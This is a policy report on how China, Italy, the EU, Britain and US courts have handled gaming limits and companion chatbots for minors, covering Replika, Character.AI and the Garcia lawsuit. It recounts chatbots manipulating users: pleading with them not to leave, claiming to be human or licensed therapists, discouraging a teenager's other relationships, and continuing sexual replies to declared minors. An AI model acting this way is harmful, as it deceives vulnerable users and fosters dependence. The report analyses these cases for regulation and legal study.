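September is also an awkward starting point because Chinese pupils go back to school then. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Potential effects of a gaming restriction policy on problematic use*, surveyed 546 students in the summer holiday, during term and in the winter holiday. The students' internet use fell once term began and partly recovered in the winter holiday. The limits were the same in both periods, so they can't explain the recovery. Wang's comparison is less open to this problem because the adults in the high school sample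 had the same holidays as the minors. It is the best evidence that the 2021 limits reduced minors' gaming.

There is much less evidence that the children benefited. Wang found no detectable improvement in school results, no clear increase in study time, and tentative signs of worse mental well-being. Scores from a mock college entrance exam taken by 19,203 final-year students in the city of Binzhou showed no robust effect either.

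### Borrowed accounts and short videos

In *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (2024), Zhou, Liao and colleagues, psychologists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, asked children how they responded to the 2021 limits. Teachers introduced the survey to 2,846 pupils in December 2021, and the researchers selected 430 who had played for at least two hours a day before the new limits. Of these, 14 percent admitted using a relative's identity and 3 percent admitted renting someone else's account. Pupils in rural areas and those who had played the most were more likely to break the rules.

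In *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, Xiao (2025) objected that the team had ignored the 2019 limits. Xiao, who also worked on the Unity study, pointed out that children who played online for two hours a day were already breaking the 90-minute rule. The survey therefore shows how children who had ignored one limit responded to a stricter one, and its results can't be generalised to all children.

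In a 2025 reply, *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues extended the analysis to 2,715 pupils with an average age of almost 11. They reported that 93.6 percent complied and that average play fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week and the legal maximum in an ordinary week was three. The researchers say the children may have included offline games, which the limits don't cover. Some children may also not have admitted to breaking the rules, since their teachers had introduced the survey.

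Wang's working paper cites reports from parents and students that about a third of minors had used a parent's account to get around the login limits. That is more than twice the share of heavy gamers who admitted using a relative's identity, but the questions and samples differed. Borrowed accounts also distort the companies' own figures. Tencent reported that minors' share of playing time had fallen by September 2021, but children who play on a parent's account count as adults.

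Many children who did stop playing stayed on their phones. Of the 430 heavy gamers, 59 percent said they watched short videos when they couldn't play, 36 percent played sports, and 23 percent switched to games without limits. Wang's study of the app market found a similar shift, with gaming apps losing ground after September 2021 while social media and e-book apps gained. That study relies on estimated iPhone downloads and revenue for users of all ages, so it is weaker evidence about children than the survey.

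A limit on one kind of app left children free to use all other kinds, including companion chatbots. None of these studies covered chatbots, so it is unknown whether any children turned to them instead of games.

### Minor mode

The next rules covered much more of what children do online. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace, which took effect on 1 January 2024. Providers of games, live streaming, video, social networking and similar services must offer a minor mode, adapted to different ages, that restricts hours, functions and content and lets guardians manage time and spending. To counter some of the workarounds, the regulations also require game companies to verify minors' identities through a single national system and bar online services from renting or selling game accounts to minors.

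A broader provision applies to all online products. Companies may not offer minors anything that induces addiction, and they must change any features or rules that might do so. They must also publish a yearly report on their measures against addiction. This provision plainly covered companion apps. The apps plausibly needed a minor mode too, as services similar to social networking, but the regulations didn't mention companion chatbots.

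In August 2023 the CAC published draft guidelines for minor mode, which proposed a daily limit of 40 minutes for children under 8, one hour for those aged 8 to 15, and two hours for those aged 16 and 17. Phones in minor mode would lock between 10 pm and 6 am. PocketGamer.biz reported the two-hour limit and the night-time lock as if they already applied.

The final guidelines, published in November 2024, kept the grading by age and divided responsibility among the device, the apps and the app store. The device has the main switch and manages total screen time. When a parent turns minor mode on, the apps are supposed to switch to their own restricted versions, so the parent doesn't have to set up each one separately. The app store is supposed to offer children suitable apps. Managing total screen time addresses a weakness of the gaming limits, because a child who leaves a game for short videos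 is still using up the day's allowance.

But minor mode relies on parents far more than the gaming limits do. A game company has to restrict any account registered to a minor, whatever the family wants. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe minor mode as a setting that phone and internet companies must offer and parents can turn on. A child using a parent's phone with the mode switched off has no limit. Yang and colleagues note that many rural children have parents who work elsewhere, and that grandparents may hand over a phone without restrictions. Zhou and colleagues found that these children were also more likely to break the gaming rules.

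### The 2023 generative AI measures

Chinese chatbots had meanwhile come under separate rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023 and still apply. They require providers to take effective measures to prevent minors from relying too much on generative AI or becoming addicted to it. The April 2023 draft covered users of all ages, but the final version limited this protection to minors.

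The measures deal mainly with content. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", use lawful training data and act against illegal output. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Singer and Sheehan explain that the measures at first gave companies no concrete way to test whether they complied. Several months later, TC260, the committee that writes technical standards for the CAC, published a document specifying how to check training data and model output for illegal content.

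The clause on minors was much vaguer. It set no hours and did not define excessive reliance or explain how a company should recognise it. Singer and Sheehan write that it came without details or follow-up enforcement.

Companion apps therefore had little reason to change. The one-hour limit didn't apply to them because they weren't online games. A regulation on synthetic media already required identity checks, but knowing a user's age doesn't restrict what a chatbot may do unless a rule sets limits for minors. The content tests also had little to do with attachment. A chatbot could avoid every forbidden political subject and still plead with a 15-year-old not to log off. Latham & Watkins wrote that the existing regulations did not fully address emotional dependency.

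The American lawsuits helped put the subject on China's policy agenda. Singer and Sheehan say that Chinese policy discussions frequently cited the Character.AI case, although China had not yet had such a highly publicised incident. In September 2025 an influential standards body released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which listed "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" among the risks of AI and warned that such products could influence users' behaviour. The framework was non-binding guidance, but three months later the CAC published draft rules for these products. According to Singer and Sheehan, the draft rules were the first time China had applied its anti-addiction tools to AI.

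## Replika: Italy's orders and the wider European rules

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), ordered the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika to stop processing the data of users in Italy. This was almost three years before China published draft rules for such chatbots. The Garante had no law on companion chatbots to apply, so it used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In the same month as the order, the company removed sexual conversation from the app worldwide, and many users reacted as if they had lost a partner.

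### From memorial to subscription

Eugenia Kuyda, head of the San Francisco start-up Luka, lost her close friend Roman Mazurenko in a road accident in 2015. She gathered his text messages, and Luka trained a chatbot on them so that people who had known him could write to it. In 2017 Luka released Replika, a companion chatbot for anyone. Luka marketed it as able to improve users' emotional wellbeing, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). PwC reports that Luka offered it in app stores to people who wanted "a friend with no judgment, drama, or social anxiety". The chatbot was supposed to develop its own personality and memories as the user talked to it.

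Users also chose whether their Replika would be a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, according to the Garante's later decision on the case, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). In early 2023 the friend option was free. A subscription for $69.99 a year let users make the Replika a romantic partner and talk to it by voice, according to a Reuters report by Anna Tong that March. About 250,000 of Replika's 2 million users paid. Many of them also used it for erotic role-play, in which the user and the chatbot describe sexual acts to each other in text.

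Luka told the Garante that it kept all adult content behind a paywall, out of minors' reach. The paywall also made romance the product Luka sold, so any rule restricting romance would directly affect its income. Xiaoice's users, by contrast, had paid nothing for their bond with the chatbot.

### The order of February 2023

The Garante opened its case after journalists tested Replika and reported risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Its *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) records that its own checks found Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. Even when users said they were under age, nothing blocked the conversation, and the chatbot kept giving replies that were clearly unsuitable for children. Reviewers in the app stores had complained of unwanted sexual content.

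Luka also gave conflicting information about who could use the app. The app stores rated it for people over 17, but the terms of service barred only children under 13 and allowed older minors to use it with a parent's permission.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for everything it does with personal data. Luka's privacy policy was so vague that the Garante could hardly tell which basis the company relied on. The Garante ruled out a contract as the basis for using children's data, because minors in Italy can't legally enter into one for a service that takes so much of their personal data. Since Luka couldn't tell children from adults, the Garante extended the order to every user in the country.

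The order limited only data processing, but a chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so Luka had to close the service in Italy. The order took effect as soon as the company received it, and disobeying it was a criminal offence. Data protection law therefore let a regulator shut down a chatbot even though it had no powers over chatbot design.

The Garante discussed emotional influence only once. It noted that Luka promised to improve users' moods and calm their anxiety, and found that features that affect a person's mood could increase the risks to fragile users. It didn't raise the issue again when it set the terms for Replika's return.

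On 22 June 2023, after a hearing and two requests from Luka to lift the order, the Garante suspended it on six conditions. Luka had to show Italian users an updated privacy policy, make it easy for them to exercise their data rights, and add an age gate asking for a date of birth to every registration page. It had to add a "cooling-off period" so that a child turned away by the gate couldn't just enter an earlier birth year. It also had to submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users report inappropriate replies. None of the conditions limited romance, time spent with Replika or any other attachment feature.

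### The end of erotic role-play

In early February 2023, users in many countries found that their Replikas had begun refusing sexual conversations. The chatbots changed the subject or coolly refused, including with subscribers who had paid for a romantic partner. Kuyda told Reuters that Luka wanted to offer a supportive friend and would draw the line at "PG-13 romance". PG-13 is the American film rating for content that may not suit children under 13.

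After weeks of protest, Luka partly reversed the change. In late March, Kuyda announced that people who had joined before 1 February could return to the earlier version, but newer users could not. She acknowledged that the sudden change had hurt many users and said the only way to make up for it was to restore their partners as they had been.

The evidence is mixed on whether the Italian order caused Luka to remove erotic role-play, though many accounts treat it as the cause because the two happened at about the same time. The Garante never told Luka to remove the feature. Its order applied only to people in Italy, who lost the whole service, but Luka changed the product for everyone else too. Kuyda told Reuters that the decision had nothing to do with the Italian authorities and that she had wanted to set safety and ethical standards before anyone forced her to. Complaints in the app stores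 also gave Luka a reason to act.

Luka's chief executive publicly denied that the restriction on sexual conversations was connected to the Garante's order, but in its letters to the Garante, Luka presented the restriction as part of its response. On 31 March 2023, it asked the Garante to lift the order and listed the measures it had taken. These included blocking Replika in Italy, adding an age gate, and limiting sexual conversations to users who were active on 1 February 2023, the day before the order. Both accounts served Luka's interests, since it had reason to appear principled in public and wanted credit from the regulator for everything it had done.

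The order caused the shutdown in Italy, and the Garante later found that Luka had introduced age checks only because of the order. Luka may have removed erotic role-play worldwide partly in response to the order, but the order didn't require this. It also didn't prevent Luka from restoring the feature in March, when Replika was still unavailable in Italy.

The Italian case changed what Luka planned to offer in Italy. In June 2023 the company promised that, once the service reopened, it would not offer sexual conversations there. Users would get a free version and a paid one that was romantic but not sexual, and Luka argued that paying by card would serve as a further age check. Luka made this offer after the hearing, while it was still trying to get the order lifted, though the Garante hadn't made it a condition.

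### What users lost

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used the removal as a natural experiment, an event researchers don't control but can study by comparing people's behaviour before and after it. They examined users' reactions in online posts, then ran experiments to test their explanation.

The proposed explanation is identity discontinuity, the feeling that the chatbot is no longer the same individual after the update. Even if its name, face and memories are unchanged, a partner who suddenly refuses affection seems like somebody else. Users who felt this more strongly were more likely to mourn and to consider the "new" Replika worth less than the "original". The experiments supported this pattern. In further studies, users of AI companions felt closer to their chatbot than to their best human friend, and reported more grief over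 losing it than over losing various other products.

This explains why the protests were about more than value for money. Many Replika users wanted a particular partner back, not just a refund for a lost feature, and Luka restored those partners in March.

People who post about their Replika are probably more attached than the average user, so this research can't establish how common grief was among all 2 million users. It also can't establish whether the mourning led to lasting damage to mental health, because detecting that would require following users for months. The finding is still relevant even if most users didn't grieve, because regulators worry mainly about the small, heavily attached group that a sudden change is likely to hurt most.

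Removing an attachment feature can therefore cause harm, even when there were good reasons not to build it. A company could reduce that harm by announcing the change well in advance and closing the feature to new users first. Luka did something close to this, but only after it had taken the feature away from everyone. Existing users stay attached under this approach, which may be more dangerous for a child than losing the feature suddenly, so a gradual end is easier to defend for adults.

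The Garante didn't deal with this problem either. Its order cut off every Italian user at once, including adults who may have relied on Replika, with no transition period and no requirement to warn them or direct them to other help. The Garante considered Replika's users fragile, so it had reason to think about how the shutdown would affect them.

### The 2025 decision

The Garante sent Luka formal charges in February 2024. Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing. In April 2025 the Garante found that Luka had breached the GDPR, and on 19 May it announced a fine of €5 million ($5.6 million).

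The Garante judged the service as it stood on 2 February 2023. It found that Luka hadn't identified a legal basis for each use of personal data, including training its language model. The privacy policy was only in English, didn't state how long the company kept data, and didn't make clear that Replika was for adults. Replika didn't check users' ages at registration or afterwards. Luka had said in 2023 that its mobile app had an age gate before the order, but the Garante concluded that it did not.

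The Garante based its age finding on data minimisation, the principle that a company may collect only the data it needs. A service for adults does not need children's data, but Luka had collected it by failing to keep children out. The chatbot's intimate conversations also put those children at particular risk. In support, the Garante cited cases of self-harm that foreign media had linked to the chatbot.

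The Garante did not uphold its finding about a legal basis for minors' data, which had been central in February 2023, and it dropped the charges on children's consent. Luka insisted that Replika was for adults only. The Garante accepted this and reasoned that the company didn't need a legal basis for data it was not supposed to be processing. This is hard to reconcile with the terms of service the Garante had quoted in 2023, which admitted teenagers with a parent's permission. The decision also means that a company can avoid the GDPR's rules on children's consent by declaring its service adults-only, though it must then show that it really tries to keep children out.

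Luka's age checks were still weak in 2025. The Garante's technicians tested the current system and found three ways around it. A child could register with a false date of birth, later enter the real one in the profile settings, and keep using the app. The 24-hour cooling-off period depended partly on a cookie, a small file stored by the browser, so a child could get around it by opening a private browsing window and signing up with another email address, even an invented one. Luka had also promised software that would recognise minors from what they wrote, but it reacted only when users stated unambiguously that they were under 18, and then merely asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

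The company had therefore formally met the 2023 conditions, but it still could not reliably keep out children who were willing to lie about their age. The Garante gave it 30 days to fix the age checks and the remaining faults in the privacy policy. The regulator approved of a new button for reporting inappropriate replies, but couldn't determine what happened after a user pressed it.

### The inquiry into training

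Along with the fine, the Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had developed the language model. It asked what data the company had used, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymized the data.

Luka had already described part of the process in May 2023. Users could mark a reply with reactions such as "like", "love", "funny" or "meaningless", and rate their satisfaction with a conversation as happy, neutral or sad. Luka combined these ratings with short extracts from the chats, removed names and other identifiers, shuffled the extracts and used the data to improve the model. It argued that this data no longer identified anyone. Luka relied on its "legitimate interest" to justify the processing, a legal basis that requires a company to weigh its own aims against users' rights. The Garante found no sign that Luka had done so, and the risk assessment Luka submitted was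 undated and unsigned.

The inquiry bears more directly on users' emotional bond with the chatbot than the age checks did, because a model that learns from "love" reactions will tend to produce more of what users love. Xiaoice's developers similarly favoured replies that kept people talking. Still, the Garante is asking whether Luka had the right to use the conversations. Under the GDPR, a company with a sound legal basis and proper anonymisation could train a chatbot to be as endearing as possible.

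### The appeal, and who may regulate Luka

The published decision carries a notice that an appeal is pending. Until the court rules, the Garante can't apply the additional penalty of publishing the full injunction, and the public version omits the amount of the fine. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) recorded the same automatic suspension when OpenAI challenged a Garante decision about ChatGPT.

OpenAI won that case for a reason that could matter to Luka. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in an EU country answers mainly to that country's data protection authority. A company without one can face the authorities of every country where it has users. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's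 new Dublin subsidiary as its European base. The Garante continued its case and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. In March 2026 the Rome court annulled the fine because responsibility had passed to Ireland before the Garante reached its final decision. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Garante has since taken its decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), off its website, at least temporarily.

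Luka had made a similar argument in 2023. It told the Garante that some of its decision-makers worked in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge. But it gave no company name, address or registration document, and its own privacy policy and terms of service didn't mention a Dutch office. The Garante therefore treated Luka as a company without a European base. OpenAI, by contrast, had formal recognition from the Irish authority.

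The OpenAI ruling would help Luka little unless the company could prove that it had a Dutch establishment before April 2025. With that proof, the ruling's reasoning would support annulling Luka's fine too. Annulment on that ground would leave the findings about children and training untested.

The Garante has continued to act against companion services. On 3 July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, €158,000, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026). The fine was about a thirtieth of Luka's, although Character.AI was open to minors and had already faced US lawsuits over harm to teenagers. Help Consumatori's *Intelligenza artificiale, il Garante privacy sanziona Character.AI* (2026) reports that the company had given users inadequate information and had been late to assess the risks to their data and to appoint an EU representative. The Garante ordered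 it to make its age checks work, stop rejected minors from registering again, make minors' profiles private by default, and report back within 120 days.

The Garante's demands of companion companies have changed little over three years. They concern who can use the service and how companies handle users' data. Other laws would have to govern how affectionate a chatbot may be or how hard it may try to keep a user talking.

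### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems directly. Its ban on harmful manipulation comes closest to a rule on attachment features. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if the company didn't intend the distortion. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, but it doesn't list loneliness.

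Suppose a user says goodnight and the chatbot begs him to stay, so he talks for another 20 minutes. The plea may well be manipulative, and it changed what he did, but 20 minutes of lost sleep is hardly significant harm. If this happens every night for a year and he loses his job, the harm is serious. An authority would then have to show that the pleas, rather than his depression or insomnia, had caused it, or at least that the pleas were likely to cause harm of that kind. The ban could cover a companion designed to isolate its users, but it is poorly suited to restricting ordinary attachment features whose effects build up slowly.

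The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The European Commission issued guidelines on the bans in July 2025, as the Garante's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026) records.

Article 50 of the Act also requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, at the latest when they first interact with it. Providers don't have to repeat the notice, whereas New York requires one every three hours. The duty doesn't apply where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, so a company such as Luka, which openly sells an AI companion, might argue that it needs no notice. That argument would be weaker if the chatbot claimed to be human, as some do when a user asks.

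In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act, mainly to give companies more time to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal kept the start dates of the manipulation ban and the duty to disclose AI. PPC Land's *Mediaset faces 30-day deadline after Italy bans Mentana deepfakes* (2026) reports that the transparency obligations start on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. The delay for high-risk systems matters little for companion chatbots, since the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing and doesn't include companionship.

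Italy's AI law of September 2025 made two other agencies the national AI authorities, and they may not benefit from what the Garante learned about Replika. The Garante complains that the law gives it no seat on the committee that coordinates their work, and hopes that later decrees will provide for cooperation.

### Proposals on design and age

The Digital Fairness Act could fill part of the gap. The Commission has been preparing it to update consumer law on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It held a public consultation between July and October 2025 and scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Consumer law could suit companion chatbots better than the AI Act's manipulation ban, because legislators can prohibit a specific practice, such as guilt-inducing messages when a user tries to leave, without requiring proof that each case caused serious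 harm. Companies will have no duties under the Digital Fairness Act until the European Parliament and the member governments agree on a text and its provisions start to apply.

In a resolution of 26 November 2025, passed by 483 votes to 92 with 86 abstentions, Parliament called for a more drastic measure, an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions. Children aged 13 to 15 could use them with their parents' consent. The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose a law to put it into effect. China's rule is stricter on virtual intimate relationships, which it bars for everyone under 18 regardless of parental consent, but Parliament's age limit would be broader because it would cover all companions, including those that act only as friends.

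A minimum age would also depend on the age checks that the Garante found easy to evade. Replika's system was flawed because it relied on what users typed about themselves, and a higher age limit gives more children a reason to lie about their age.

### Britain

Britain left the EU before the AI Act existed and regulates online harm through its Online Safety Act of 2023. Parliament wrote that law mainly for social media and search engines, so whether it covers a chatbot depends on how the service works. Ofcom, the communications regulator, said in an open letter in November 2024 that the Act covers services where users can share chatbots or their output with other users. This includes platforms like Character.AI, where people publish characters for others to talk to. Chatbots that search the live web can fall under the rules for search engines.

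A private companion that talks to one user and does neither of these things can fall outside both categories. The Act's separate rules on pornography may still apply and require strong age checks, but the rules for a company's own pornographic content exempt text-only material. Explicit pictures from a chatbot would therefore require age checks, while the written erotic role-play that Replika removed in 2023 would not.

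In February 2026 the British government announced that it would close this gap by bringing all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would matter in the worst cases, such as when a chatbot encourages suicide, which is a crime in Britain. They would do little about emotional dependence, since a chatbot can legally tell a lonely adult every night that it loves him and can't bear for him to go.

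## Character.AI: lawsuits over teenagers and the end of open-ended chat for minors

European authorities dealt with Replika through data protection law, but in the United States much of the early pressure on companion companies came from parents, who sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over harm to their children. The best-known cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused that harm. The company changed its product several times while the suits were pending, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

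### A catalogue of characters

Character.AI users choose from a catalogue of characters, whereas Xiaoice had a single persona and each Replika user shapes a single companion. The characters range from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities such as Elon Musk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Anyone can create a character by giving it a name, a description and a "definition", and can keep it private or share it. Users can also write personas for themselves, which affect how the characters treat them.

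In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised allegations that custom characters depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data. These allegations would counter any attempt by the company to blame users for what their characters do.

Role-play also makes it harder to recognise a user in danger, because someone who writes about death may be suicidal or may be speaking as a character in a tragedy. A filter that interrupts every sad scene would spoil the app for people writing fiction, but one that treats everything as fiction would miss users who need help. Similarly, a chatbot can say "I'm a real person" as a normal line in a story, but it is lying if it says so to a child who sincerely wants to know.

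Character.AI attracted many young people. Until about August 2024 it was rated for ages 12 and over. According to a court filing by state attorneys general, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), company records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, of which over 2.1 million, about a tenth, had a declared age under 18. The real share was probably higher, because a child could enter a false date of birth.

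### What Megan Garcia alleged

Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in October 2024. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. When deciding such a request, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Judge Conway's account of Sewell's life relies on Garcia's allegations, which no jury tested.

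Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. The conversations became romantic and sometimes sexual. The Daenerys character said it loved him and asked him not to entertain the romantic interests of other women.

Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and left his school basketball team. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. In an undated journal entry he wrote that he couldn't go a single day without the character. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few affectionate messages with the Daenerys character and killed himself.

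Garcia blamed the app's design as well as the content of the chats. The characters wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", stuttered to seem nervous, and showed the moving dots that a messaging app shows while someone types. Many insisted they were real people when users asked. Some presented themselves as psychologists or therapists, and Sewell had talked to one described as a licensed therapist. The app didn't confirm users' ages, had no proper way to report a problem and didn't let users exclude indecent content. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also objected to the chatbots' memory, which she said captured "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

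Most of these are attachment features or missing protections that a company could change without shutting down the app. This made Garcia's case stronger than if she had objected only to particular sentences, because American courts rarely hold a publisher liable for the ideas in a book or game.

### The ruling on the app as a product

On 21 May 2025 Conway let nearly all of Garcia's claims go forward. One was strict product liability, which lets an injured person win without proving that the maker was careless. It applies only to defective products, and the company argued that Character.AI was a service.

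Florida law doesn't define "product", and the standard examples are objects such as cars and chairs. Courts elsewhere had refused to treat the ideas in video games and the text of Dungeons & Dragons books as products. But a Florida trial court had held that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product, in a case where the plaintiff said its design had distracted a driver and caused a crash. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, treats her decision as an extension of the reasoning courts had already applied to social media addiction.

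The negligence claim required a duty of care. The company argued that it had no special relationship with Sewell, and Garcia found no precedent for comparing it to a hospital responsible for a patient. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the risks when they released the app, and Conway found this allegation sufficient.

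She also allowed claims that the company had failed to warn parents, had deceived users about whether characters were real, and had broken a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children under 16. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

Google also remained a defendant. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model, at Google, which declined to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that year to found Character Technologies. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal under which Google licensed its technology and rehired both men. Garcia argued that Google had supplied part of the product and had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute something dangerous. Conway thought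 the alleged facts could support both theories. Google told Law360 that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it had not designed or managed the app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge could not yet consider evidence of anything Google had done since 2021 to correct the problems.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

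The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. The amendment restricts the government, but it also matters in private lawsuits because a court that awards damages for speech uses government power to penalise it.

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so the company relied on its users' right to receive speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert that right, comparing it to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a drinking-age law on behalf of its young male customers.

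The company then had to show that the characters' output was speech. It compared its chatbots to video game characters and people on social media, because courts have protected interactions with both. Conway replied that the company needed to explain *how* the chatbots were similar. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. She wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

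Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett on content moderation. Barrett contrasted an algorithm that carries out its owners' decision to remove a particular view with an AI system that the owners simply tell to remove "hateful" posts. She questioned whether any human had made an expressive choice in the second case. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the second case.

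The judge said only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage of the case. This left open whether chatbot output can ever be speech, and the company could have tried again with more evidence. Payne (2025), in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, reported that the free-speech defence had failed "at least for now".

Free-speech advocates objected. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the civil liberties group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory, and *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that she got it wrong. The critics have a point. Conway agreed that the users' right to receive speech was at stake, but she decided the matter by asking whether a human speaker had chosen the message, even though a reader can learn from a text whoever or whatever produced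 it.

But the company's argument went too far in the other direction. If the First Amendment barred every claim, a company could escape liability for having no age check merely because its product generates words. Even if a higher court rules that chatbot output is speech, claims about age checks and reporting tools could survive, because they don't depend on what the chatbot said. The claim about human mannerisms would be more likely to fail, because a mannerism such as "uhm" is part of what the chatbot says as well as a design choice.

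### The settlements

Other families had sued by then. In Colorado, the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who killed herself in 2023, filed a case in September 2025. That month, a mother who had sued anonymously spoke publicly for the first time, in testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). She said Character.AI chatbots had groomed and psychologically abused her autistic teenage son. He had downloaded the app in 2023, when Apple's App Store rated it 12+.

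On 7 January 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. The filings described a "mediated settlement in principle", which still had to be finalised (AFP, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, 2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The terms were not public when the agreement was announced.

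The settlement means no jury will decide whether Character.AI was defective or whether its design caused Sewell's death. Causation would have been a difficult question at trial. Sewell had a diagnosed anxiety disorder, and the defendants could have argued that he turned to the app because he was already unwell. Garcia could have pointed to how quickly he changed after he started using it. A trial might also have made public the company's internal documents on why it made the characters so humanlike.

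The speech question also remains open. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but a district court's order doesn't bind them. The order also established only that Garcia's claims could proceed, assuming her allegations were true. The next company to face such a suit can make the same First Amendment argument, perhaps with a better explanation of why its chatbot's words express ideas.

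### What the company changed, and when

Character Technologies introduced its protections for minors in stages.

| Date | Change | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| About August 2024 | Age rating raised from 12+ to 17+ | Sewell had died in February; Garcia had not yet sued |
| October 2024 | Stricter models for minors, a clearer AI reminder and a notice after an hour of use announced | Garcia sued the same week |
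| December 2024 | Separate model for under-18s | Families in Texas had sued days earlier |
| March 2025 | Weekly reports for parents | Both suits were pending; California legislators were considering a companion bill |
| 29 October 2025 | Daily limit of two hours on minors' chats; new age assurance announced | More families had sued; California's law had been signed but was not in force |
| 25 November 2025 | End of open-ended chat for minors | New York's law had been in force for 20 days |

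The separate model gave teenagers more conservative replies, particularly about romance, and the company added filters on what they could write and read. The hourly notice appeared earlier in a session than the break reminders that China and California now require but, like them, didn't force anyone to stop.

The weekly report showed parents how long their child spent on the app each day and which characters the child talked to most, but not the conversations. Teenagers had to enter a parent's email address themselves, so the report was of little use if a child wanted to keep the app secret. Even a parent who received it might not have realised that a familiar television character had become their child's romantic partner.

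All of these measures left the relationship between a teenager and a character in place, but in October 2025 Character.AI announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat with the characters by 25 November (Nolan, 2025). Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, and this limit would gradually fall, according to Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*. Teenagers had almost four weeks to prepare, whereas Replika's users had lost erotic role-play without warning. The daily limit was a way of phasing out the chats, and it lasted too briefly to show much about whether such limits work in the long run.

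TechYes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* explains that the company built a model to identify minors, which estimates age partly from the characters a person chooses to talk to. The company combined this model with outside services such as Persona, which verifies identities. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that the announcement immediately raised questions about how the checks would work, although child safety advocates welcomed the ban.

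Teenagers could no longer chat with the characters, but they could make videos and streams with them and use a new product called Stories, where the user picks characters and a premise, and the system writes the plot and offers choices along the way. Stories keeps the familiar characters but gives a lonely teenager much less room to confide in one every night.

### Lawsuits or legislation?

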